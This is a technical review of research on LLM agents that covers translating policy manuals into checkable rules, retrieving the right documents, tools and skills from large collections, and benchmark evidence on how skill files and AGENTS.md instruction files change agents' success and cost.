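A program can't enforce a manual until its rules are translated into formulas. In MENTOR, one LLM writes the formulas while another writes example runs and labels them compliant or not. A program finds the cases where the formulas and labels disagree, and a third LLM resolves any disagreements that remain. Agreement is evidence that the formulas match the manual, but not proof, because two models can misread the same sentence in the same way.

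The agent's success depends heavily on which model translates the manual into rules. A Qwen3-8B agent had a 64% chance of succeeding in all three runs of an Operations task with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8. In some domains, the model that labels the text matters even more. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the same agent scored 80% when GPT-4.1 labeled the text but 2–7% with most of the open models, far worse than with no check. Correct rules don't help if the program applies them to the wrong facts. A small open model that Anand and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's labels did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, so the labeling problem seems fixable.

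Writing an ambiguous rule as a formula doesn't settle what its author meant. Suppose a manual says "Refund only within 30 days of delivery," and a customer asks for a refund on day 29 but the manager approves it on day 32. The deadline might apply to the request or to the payment. An LLM that rereads the rule each time may give different customers different answers, while a formula gives them all the same answer, which may be wrong. The manual's author has to decide which meaning is right. The agent also needs to find the right manual, which is a separate problem when a company has hundreds.

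The gates and PolicyGuide both let a tool call through if the checker crashes, so that a bug doesn't stop the agent. For refunds, a company might prefer to stop the payment and bring in an employee.

MENTOR checks only tool calls. Anand and colleagues say it doesn't suit tasks that involve talking with people. The refund agent could obey every formula and still tell the customer that a refund is certain before the manager has answered. PolicyGuide reads the conversation, but its verifier runs before the agent writes its reply, so nothing checks that reply.

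## Retrieving the right documents, tools and skills

Checking an agent's actions against a manual helps only if the manual applies to the task. A bank may have hundreds of policies, and some tool collections have thousands of entries, so the agent or its harness has to search for the few items a task needs.

### How a search works

Suppose the refund desk now has 500 documents, and the owner of the $240 coffee machine writes, "It leaks and I want my money back." A search has four steps:

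1. The agent or the harness writes a query. A simple harness uses the customer's message unchanged, while an agent can write its own query, such as "refund approval limit".
2. A program scores every document against the query.
3. The program returns the k documents with the highest scores, often 5 or 10.
4. The agent chooses what to load. With skills, it usually sees only names and descriptions at first, and opens the ones that look useful.

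*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) divides scoring methods into lexical ones, which match words, semantic ones, which match meaning, and hybrids of the two. A common lexical method is BM25, which scores document d for query q as

score(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (a + 1) / [f(t, d) + a · (1 − b + b · len(d) / L)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the average document length, and a and b are constants. IDF(t) is larger for words that few documents contain, so a match on "approval" counts for more than a match on "customer". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long documents score lower than short ones with the same matches.

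A BM25 search for "money back" would miss a policy that only uses the word "refund". Semantic search avoids this by using a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and a document's score is usually the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's. But embeddings may not preserve exact strings, such as order numbers or tool names.

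Neither method is likely to find the $200 rule from the customer's message, because the message doesn't mention the price or a manager. An agent could find it by reading the refund policy, noticing a reference to approvals and searching again. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) found that an agent that searched repeatedly did much better than a single embedding search on two difficult benchmarks, though it used more computing power.

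### Measuring a search with recall@k

Researchers usually score a search by recall@k, which is the share of the needed items that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = (needed items in the first k results) / (all needed items)

Suppose the coffee machine case needs the refund policy, the approval limits and the guide to issue_refund. If these come first, third and eighth in the results, recall@3 and recall@5 are both 2/3, and recall@10 is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

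A search that finds two of three needed documents has a recall of 2/3, but if the missing document contains the approval limits, the agent may pay a refund that breaks the rules. Some researchers therefore also report completeness, the share of tasks for which the search found every needed item. Recall can also underestimate search methods. According to *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026), this happens when tests accept only one correct tool, because returning an equivalent tool earns no credit.

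### Searching a bank's policies

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) extends τ-bench with customer support for a fictional bank. The bank has 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all, covering its products, internal procedures and tools. Each of the 97 tasks needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can't use any of these until it finds the document describing it.

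As in τ-bench, whether a run succeeds depends on the final state of the database. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's rules and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. An agent that doesn't find those rules will do what the customer asked and fail.

The table shows the share of runs that succeeded. In the "terminal" column, the agent had the documents as files and searched them with ordinary commands such as grep, which finds lines containing a given string. In the last column, the researchers put the needed documents directly into the context.

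| Model | BM25 | Embeddings | Terminal | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.5% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
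| Average | 17.0% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 32.2% |

Changing the search method made a small difference, with the terminal about 2 points ahead on average. The model's queries mattered more. With the same embedding search, Opus 4.5 found 57% of the needed documents, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Agents made up for weaker methods by searching more, with about 10 searches per task using embeddings and 14.5 using grep, which made customers wait longer.

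Shi and colleagues found that putting all 698 documents in the context worked worse than searching them. When given all of them, the best models passed only about 12% of the tasks. With no documents, the average pass rate was about 2%, so the agents could rarely guess the bank's rules.

### When the right documents aren't enough

Supplying the right documents raised the average by 13 points over the best search method, but about two-thirds of runs still failed. Opus 4.5 gained 15 points and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning gained 7, so better search would help some models much more than others.

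Many of the remaining failures came from rules that affect each other. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another, a customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all the disputes, and many agents paid the credits without checking. An LLM-assisted analysis of failures in all the conditions attributed about 14.5% to connections between products, 5% to the order of requests and 4% to trusting the customer. About 23% involved inefficient searches or unjustified assumptions, such as taking a question about "accounts" to be about credit cards.

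*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports a similar split on the same banking tasks. Skill files helped when the agent already had the right documents, but noisy embedding search sharply lowered every agent's results.

Newer models do much better. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 37.4% when it could choose among all the search methods. It searched about 9 times per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, and wrote more precise queries. The strongest agents also searched again when the conversation changed, for example to find the procedure for an increasingly frustrated customer. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max now scores 51.3% and Grok 4.6 scores 50.7%, well above the best result in the original study when models were given the right documents.

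Part of this rise may come from corrections to the benchmark. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a check of 2,572 failed runs that found tasks no correct agent could pass, because the expected outcome depended on something the policy left open or contradicted. The early scores were therefore somewhat too low, but even the best current models fail about half the tasks.

### Finding one tool among thousands

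Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how much tool search contributes to agents' failures. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen et al., 2025) tested agents on 95 everyday tasks with a search over 527 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, and most other models completed 30–50%. People sorted the failures of Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 by cause, and nearly half were retrieval errors, in which the agent wrote a reasonable query but the search missed a suitable tool. In one case, the agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the search missed a downloader whose description included "extract audio tracks".

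Mo and colleagues counted bad queries separately. For example, an agent asked to summarise the news and save it as a PDF might search for a single tool that does both, when the collection has a separate tool for each. Returning five tools per search instead of one raised Sonnet 4's success from 64% to 79%, but returning ten made no further difference. The two Claude models together failed only about 48 runs, so the shares are rough.

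*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools. Agents either searched for tools or received the ones each task needed. The table shows average scores out of 100, including partial credit, on 175 tasks.

| Model | Searching for tools | Right tools supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| o3 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
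| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.1 | 49.3 |

Having to search for tools lowered GPT-5's score by only 2 points but GPT-5 mini's by 17. Search worked better when the agent wrote the queries. Searching with the task description found 16% of the needed tools in the top 20 results, while GPT-4.1's own queries found 45% and returned fewer tools. A task description often has little in common with the tools the task requires. For example, backing up a storage account may require a tool that assigns roles. Stronger agents also noticed dependencies between tools. After finding a messaging tool that required a username, one agent searched for a tool that could look up usernames.

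Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In most of these failures, the agent did not follow the instructions. In 33% of the failures, it found a tool that seemed relevant and changed the task to fit it, such as posting in a channel when the task called for a direct message. In 50%, it found the right tools but ignored details, for example by deleting only some of the repositories it had to delete. The researchers suspect that the extra searching and longer context make the model worse at following instructions.

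The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. They covered different models and tool collections, and the message posted in the wrong place is partly a search failure, since the agent might have acted correctly if the right tool had come up first. A better search engine would fix the YouTube case but not the half-deleted repositories.

More recent work suggests reporting the ability to find tools separately from the ability to use them. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), four models succeeded in 37–54% of runs when they had about eight preselected tools per task. According to the paper, these rates don't carry over to an agent that must find its tools among all 1,168 in the catalogue, because a test with search measures the search engine as well as the agent.

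### Choosing from 34,198 skills

Skills raise the same problem, and the best available skill may only partly fit the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs demanding professional tasks with skills that people selected for them. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some of these skills nearly give away the solution. For a task about identifying days of flooding, the three supplied skills explain which data service to use, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days. Liu, Ji and colleagues therefore collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and tested agents under less convenient conditions.

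They first measured how well Claude Opus 4.6 found a task's own skills after they had mixed them into the collection.

| Search method | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search with the task description | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agent with keyword search | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agent with embedding search | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agent with both, names and descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
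| Agent with both, including the skills' full text | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Letting the agent search repeatedly raised recall@5 by 16 points with the same embedding method, but even the best method missed about a third of the needed skills. The poor result for keyword search may not generalize. *Skill-Venus* (2026), from Ant Group, found that BM25 keyword search beat general-purpose embedding models on short queries agents wrote while working (29% recall@5 against 23–24%), but did much worse on complete user requests (36% against 60–62%). Giving the agent both keyword and embedding search seems safer than choosing one.

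Liu, Ji and colleagues then ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under increasingly realistic conditions. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's results.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, free to choose which to load | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with similar ones, five in total | 43.5% |
| Five skills it found itself, with the task's own in the collection | 40.1% |
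| Five skills it found itself, without the task's own in the collection | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Most of the loss, about 12 points, came when the agent had to choose among skills it already had. Having to search for them lowered performance by another 3 points. When the agent could choose freely, it loaded all of the task's skills in only 49% of runs, and mixing in similar skills reduced this to 31%. In the most realistic condition, it loaded any skill in just 16% of runs.

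The two weaker models ended slightly below their baselines, Kimi K2.5 at 19.8% against 21.8% and Qwen3.5-397B at 19.7% against 20.5%. Liu, Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. They may be right, but with 252 runs per condition, differences this small could easily be chance. It is clearer that almost all the benefit of skills disappeared, since Kimi had passed 38.9% with the task's own skills.

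### Adapting skills to the task

An agent can also rewrite the skills it retrieves. In the version that worked best, the agent read the task and the retrieved skills, tried to solve the task, judged its own attempt without seeing the tests, and wrote a new set of skills for a fresh attempt. In one programming task, it combined parts of two skills into a new one that supplied a function neither contained.

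When the collection included the task's own skills, this raised Claude's success from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without those skills, Claude's success went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Claude had an extra attempt in both conditions, so the attempt alone probably doesn't explain its gain. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies useful material but can't replace missing material.

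On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark with no skills written for it, Claude passed 57.7% of tasks without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% after rewriting the retrieved skills for the task. Improving each skill in advance, without knowing the task, took less computation at run time but raised the pass rate only to 63.3%.

### A few bundled skills or a crowded library

Li and colleagues conclude that discovering skills is usually not the bottleneck, which seems to contradict these results. But each task in SkillsBench comes with only its own skills, about 2.5 on average. The agent has few wrong skills to choose from, so most of its failures come after it has opened a skill. Li and colleagues also count a run as using skills if it opens at least one, which is easier than opening every skill it needs.

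Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested the effect of library size by adding up to 10,000 irrelevant skills while keeping 82 SkillsBench tasks and their skills the same. Each agent could see the name and description of every skill, so it didn't need to search. The table shows averages for three open models.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills that agents opened | Runs that opened no skill | Success |
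|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The agents mostly stopped opening skills at all, and rarely opened the wrong ones. Yet when the same models picked relevant skills from the same long list without doing the task, they found 73.9% of the needed ones. The models could evidently recognise most of the right skills, but often failed to look for them while working on the task.

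In a smaller test on 10 tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the number of added tokens wasn't the main reason agents missed them. Telling agents to plan which skills to use before starting raised the share to only 44.6%. In one run, an agent planned to load three skills, opened one and failed.

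Success rates can hide this problem. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81% of the needed skills before 1,000 more were added to the library, and 31% afterward. Its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, because it could often succeed without them.

Library size isn't the only reason agents fail to open relevant skills. In the study by Liu, Ji and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in 62% of runs when only the task's own skills were available, while Kimi K2.5, in a different harness, did so in 86%. Kimi's success rate was no higher, so opening a skill doesn't guarantee that an agent uses it well.

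A simple remedy is to select skills in a separate step before the agent starts the task. When a first model call picked up to five skills and the agent saw only those, success with 1,000 irrelevant skills rose from 38.6% to 51.6%, and the tokens per run fell from about 2 million to 0.55 million. With 10,000 skills, the full list no longer fits in the model's context, so Liu, Chen and Zhang had a model write several queries, collected candidates by embedding search and let the model choose among them. Success was 50.4%, compared with 41.5% for a single embedding search. But an agent restricted to five skills can't use another one if it later needs it. The selected skills may also each be relevant but not work together. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) tries to solve this problem by scoring combinations as well as single skills.

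Skill-Venus instead lets the agent search a collection of 965,000 skills whenever a new need arises. Its search model learned from records of which skills had helped agents make progress. The table shows the average share of test points that Qwen3.8-27B earned on two sets of tasks.

| Access to skills | Skill-Venus's own 250 tasks | SkillEval-v1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 68.8% |
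| Search with BM25 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Search with the trained model | 71.5% | 73.5% |
| The right skills installed in advance | 82.5% | 81.5% |

The gains on the first set are large partly because the researchers chose tasks on which skills had already helped. On SkillEval-v1, the trained search found only a third of the needed skills and produced a little over a third of the possible gain. The collection also contained the right skills for every task, and a company can't assume that a public library will.

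## Skills and repository instruction files: measured gains and costs

Researchers have measured the effects of skills and standing instruction files such as AGENTS.md by running the same tasks with and without them. Skills that people had selected for specialised tasks raised success by about 17 points on average. Ordinary software skills and instruction files barely changed success, and the instruction files made agents more expensive to run.

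### What a skill contains and when the agent reads it

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a skill from a tool, which performs one action, and from a plan, which serves one task. A skill is a reusable procedure that may call several tools.

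The refund desk's skill could be a folder called refund-handling with this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: refund-handling
description: Rules for paying refunds. Use when a customer wants money back.
---
1. Call find_order and read the price and delivery date.
2. Run scripts/days_since_delivery.py. Above 30 days, refuse.
3. Above $200, call request_approval and continue only after a "yes".
4. Call issue_refund.
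For damaged items, read references/damaged-items.md first.
```

Harnesses usually load a skill in stages, a method known as progressive disclosure:

1. When a session starts, the harness lists the name and description of every skill in the context.
2. If a customer asks for money back, the agent sees that the description fits and opens SKILL.md.
3. The agent opens damaged-items.md only if the item is damaged.

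Showing an agent only the names and descriptions of skills until it opens one saves a lot of context. Li and colleagues, who created SkillsBench, examined about 767,000 published skills and found that the median SKILL.md has roughly 1,200 tokens. At that size, 100 skills would take up 120,000 tokens in full. Their names and descriptions might take up 7,500, based on the roughly 300 characters per skill in a list that Zhang and Long (2026) examined in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* However, the agent may not open a skill it needs. In SkillsBench, the share of runs in which agents opened at least one of the task's skills ranged from 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 99% for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness.

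Unlike with a skill, the harness puts all of an AGENTS.md file into the context at the start of every session. The file sits in a code repository (Claude Code uses the name CLAUDE.md) and typically describes the layout of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. The agent can't fail to open it, but the text takes up context even in sessions where it is irrelevant. At the refund desk, a standing file would suit the rule "never pay a refund without finding the order", while the procedure for damaged items belongs in a skill.

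### SkillsBench: the same tasks with and without skills

Li and colleagues selected 87 tasks in eight domains from the 400 that contributors submitted. They estimate that all but six would each take a specialist more than an hour. A program checks each result. Each of 18 model-harness pairs ran every task three times with the task's own skills and three times without them, for a total of 9,396 runs.

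Average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 pairs improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The table shows nine of them.

| Model and harness | No skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
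| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenHands | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 pairs | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

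An agent that already solves half the tasks has less room to improve than one that solves a quarter. Normalised gain accounts for this by dividing the gain by the share of tasks the agent failed without skills:

g = (success with skills − success without) / (100% − success without)

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, this gives (66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37.0%, which is the share of its failures that the skills removed. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more points (23.2), but the skills removed only 31.8% of its failures. Normalised gain can make small changes near 100% look large. For example, an improvement from 96% to 98% is a normalised gain of 50%.

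The harness affected how much a model gained from skills. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same success rate without skills in Claude Code and OpenHands, but with skills it scored 8 points higher in Claude Code. One possible reason is that OpenHands adds its own skills. Zhang and Long report that 155 of 184 OpenHands runs with skills also listed 48 built-in ones, as did 4 of 6 runs that supposedly had no skills. Tests of three models in two harnesses each can't show whether the built-in skills caused the smaller gains, but these skills do make the "no skills" condition different in each harness.

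Skills had no consistent effect on cost. With them, the average cost of a run rose from $5.21 to $6.74 for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, fell from $22.70 to $14.02 for Opus 4.8 in OpenHands, and stayed at about $3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

These results supersede those from February 2026, which Jiang and colleagues cite. The earlier results showed a gain of 16.2 points from curated skills (those that people selected) and a loss of 1.3 points from skills that agents wrote themselves. The average gain from curated skills has hardly changed, but the result for self-written skills is now much worse. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also uses an earlier version, with 84 tasks in 11 domains.

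### Domain, number and length

| Domain | Gain in points | No skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
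| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think that skills help most where a model's training covered the specialised procedures poorly. On a task about investment funds' regulatory filings, no agent succeeded without skills, but agents succeeded in 68.5% of runs when given skills that explained where to find the filings and how to compare them.

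With so few tasks per domain, one task can strongly affect the average. In software engineering, the success rate on a task about replaying a cache rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. That task accounts for half the domain's gain, and the other 15 gained about 6 points on average.

The researchers also grouped the tasks by how many skills they had and by the total length of those skills.

| Group | Tasks | Gain in points |
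|---|---|---|
| 1 skill | 23 | 18.0 |
| 2–3 skills | 43 | 19.0 |
| 4 or more skills | 21 | 10.1 |
| Compact (shortest quarter) | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive (longest 5%) | 5 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work better than comprehensive ones. That is plausible, but they compared groups of different tasks and didn't test a long skill against a shortened version on the same task. Tasks with four or more skills weren't harder for unaided agents, who solved 32–35% in each of the three groups, but the tasks may differ in other ways. The result for comprehensive skills rests on only five tasks.

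### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

For three of the pairs, Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could write its own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it. In a new session, an agent solved the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
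| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points even though the researchers had set it to reason longer than in the runs without skills.

Li and colleagues read a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never mentioned or opened the new skills. That doesn't explain the loss, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one without any. With Claude Code, the skill-writing and solving sessions shared one workspace and time limit, and writing the skills sometimes took all the time. On one task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill but saved it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task.

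The result therefore applies to this procedure, in which the agent writes skills before it has any experience with the task. Researchers have also had agents write skills after attempting similar tasks, with different results.

### How close the skills come to giving the answer

Liu, Ji and colleagues objected that some of the curated skills nearly give away the solution, a problem Li and colleagues had tried to prevent. Contributors had to use skills from public repositories or their own earlier work, and the task instructions could not name the skills. An automated check rejected any skill that contained a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands, and a maintainer reviewed every task.

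These checks catch copied answers, but not a skill that contains a requirement missing from the task. Zhang and Long found three such tasks. In one, the agent must find the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of the reference value. The result depends on how the agent projects the globe onto a flat map. Three methods give 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km, and only 3,878 passes. The required projection is specified in the skill but not in the task instructions.

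In another task, the agent fills a spreadsheet with formulas. The grader reads only the formulas' stored results, so it treats a correct workbook as empty if the agent hasn't recalculated it. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. Zhang and Long don't think anyone wrote the skill to suit the grader, since recalculating is good practice. But a person who opened the file in Excel would see the right numbers even without this step.

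The three tasks account for 17% of the total gain in the public records that Zhang and Long analysed. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points, so most of the benefit remains. The two tasks described above account for about 9 of the 28.8 points gained in natural science. The audit wasn't exhaustive, and Zhang and Long suggest checking the two tasks with the next largest gains.

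The choice of tasks is a larger problem. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and contributors had to submit tasks that were "significantly easier with Skills". The researchers also chose skills that averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their own quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. The 16.6-point gain is therefore a fair estimate of what good skills add where people already know that skills help, but it overestimates what an ordinary skill adds to an ordinary task.

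SkillsBench also lacks a control for length. Skills add text to the context, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the length of that text rather than its content. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) controlled for length in web development skills by giving agents unrelated text of the same length. The average effect of the skills was negative, with losses on easy tasks and gains from a small minority of skills. Unrelated text alone seems unlikely to raise success by 16 points, so the missing control probably matters more for finding out which parts of a skill help than for finding out whether the skills help.

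### Whether the 13 losses are real

The success rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drops were 7.4 percentage points each, on a task about scheduling exams and another about detecting network intrusions. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so even these drops mean only four fewer successes, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and Long tested this on 83 tasks by repeatedly shuffling which runs counted as having skills, to see how large a difference chance would produce. Thirty tasks had significant gains, and none had a significant loss. But the test could have missed real harm because there were so few runs. They estimate that it could reliably detect only losses larger than about 24 to 30 points.

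They also looked for harm in specific combinations of task, model and harness. They used some of the runs to pick the combinations that did worse with skills, then checked the remaining runs. The average loss was 55.6 points in the first set of runs and 6.9 in the second. Most of the apparent harm was due to chance, but the remaining loss was statistically significant, so some skills probably do hurt some agents. Three runs per condition aren't enough to tell which ones.

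This matters for companies that want to switch off skills their agents no longer need. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time with or without a skill, three runs without the skill will all succeed 34% of the time (0.7³). A rule that drops the skill after three such successes, and is scored on the same runs, records 100% in these cases instead of 70%. The rule appears to gain about 10 points overall (0.34 × 30), even though dropping the skill changed nothing. Zhang and Long found that such rules seemed to gain 1.7 to 2.8 points on the recorded runs but had no significant benefit on runs held back for testing.

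### SWE-Skills-Bench: public skills for software work

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) built its tasks from 98 public software skills, each paired with a real code repository. An LLM read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks that should require it, along with tests. Four agents attempted every task once with the skill and once without: GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6 in Codex, and Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The harness loaded the skill at the start, so agents couldn't miss it.

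The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, and the change was less than one point for every agent. Of the 98 skills, four helped, two hurt, and 92 had no statistically significant effect. At the threshold Han and colleagues used, about five skills in 98 would look significant by chance, so the smaller effects among the six may not be real.

Two of the effects are too large and consistent to dismiss. A skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, raised the share of tests passed by 17.7 points and helped all four agents. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in 20 without it, and in the rest they wrote their own, less reliable code. A skill for asynchronous Python code lowered the share of tests passed by 17 points and hurt all four agents. Han and colleagues think that agents copy templates from harmful skills even when these conflict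 with the task's instructions.

A skill's value also depends on what the agent already does. One skill for a testing framework raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 41 points, because without the skill the agent installed the necessary software in only four of ten tasks. The other agents installed the software in nine or ten tasks anyway, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. When Kimi K2.6 ran in two different harnesses, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other, although some of these reversals must be noise because each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

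The tasks should have favoured skills, since the LLM wrote them to match what each skill teaches. But they came with detailed acceptance criteria, which may have given agents some of the information in the skills. Unlike Li and colleagues, Han and colleagues didn't reject tasks on which the skill made no difference.

### AGENTS.md files in 12 repositories

Gains from AGENTS.md files are harder to measure because older coding benchmarks come from repositories without one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study from ETH Zurich, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) searched 5,694 past code changes and built 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. LLM agents wrote the task descriptions and most of the tests, and the researchers checked them by hand. They also used SWE-bench Lite, an established set of 300 tasks from repositories without instruction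 files.

Four coding agents attempted the tasks once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's recommended setup command. On the 138 new tasks, they also tried the developers' own files. The table shows success rates on these new tasks, each with a standard error of about 4 points.

| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
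| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37), but neither change was statistically significant. They raised the cost of the runs by 20% and 23%, which was significant. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and cost by up to 19%. Their success rate was about 4 points higher than that of the model-written files, a significant difference (p = 0.038).

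The files failed even though agents followed them. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With these instructions, they also ran more tests, read more files and searched more. GPT-5.2 used about 22% more reasoning tokens with a model-written file on SWE-bench Lite. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from these files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, and its success rate barely changed.

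Following the instructions made agents more thorough but not more successful, at least as measured by these tests. The tests check whether the code works, not whether the agent followed the project's style or used its preferred tools. Developers may value that compliance enough to pay 20% more.

### An overview the agent could find for itself

Almost all the instruction files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B-Coder wrote included an overview of the repository, which should help an agent find the right code. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the overviews didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the original developers had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer, because it kept searching for and rereading instruction files that were already in its context.

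The researchers suspected that the model-written files repeated existing documentation. To check, they deleted the repositories' other documentation, including README files and example code, and retested three of the agents. Model-written files now raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, and the test left out Claude Code to save money. But the test is the most direct evidence that redundancy reduces the files' value, because it compares the same files with and without other sources of the same information.

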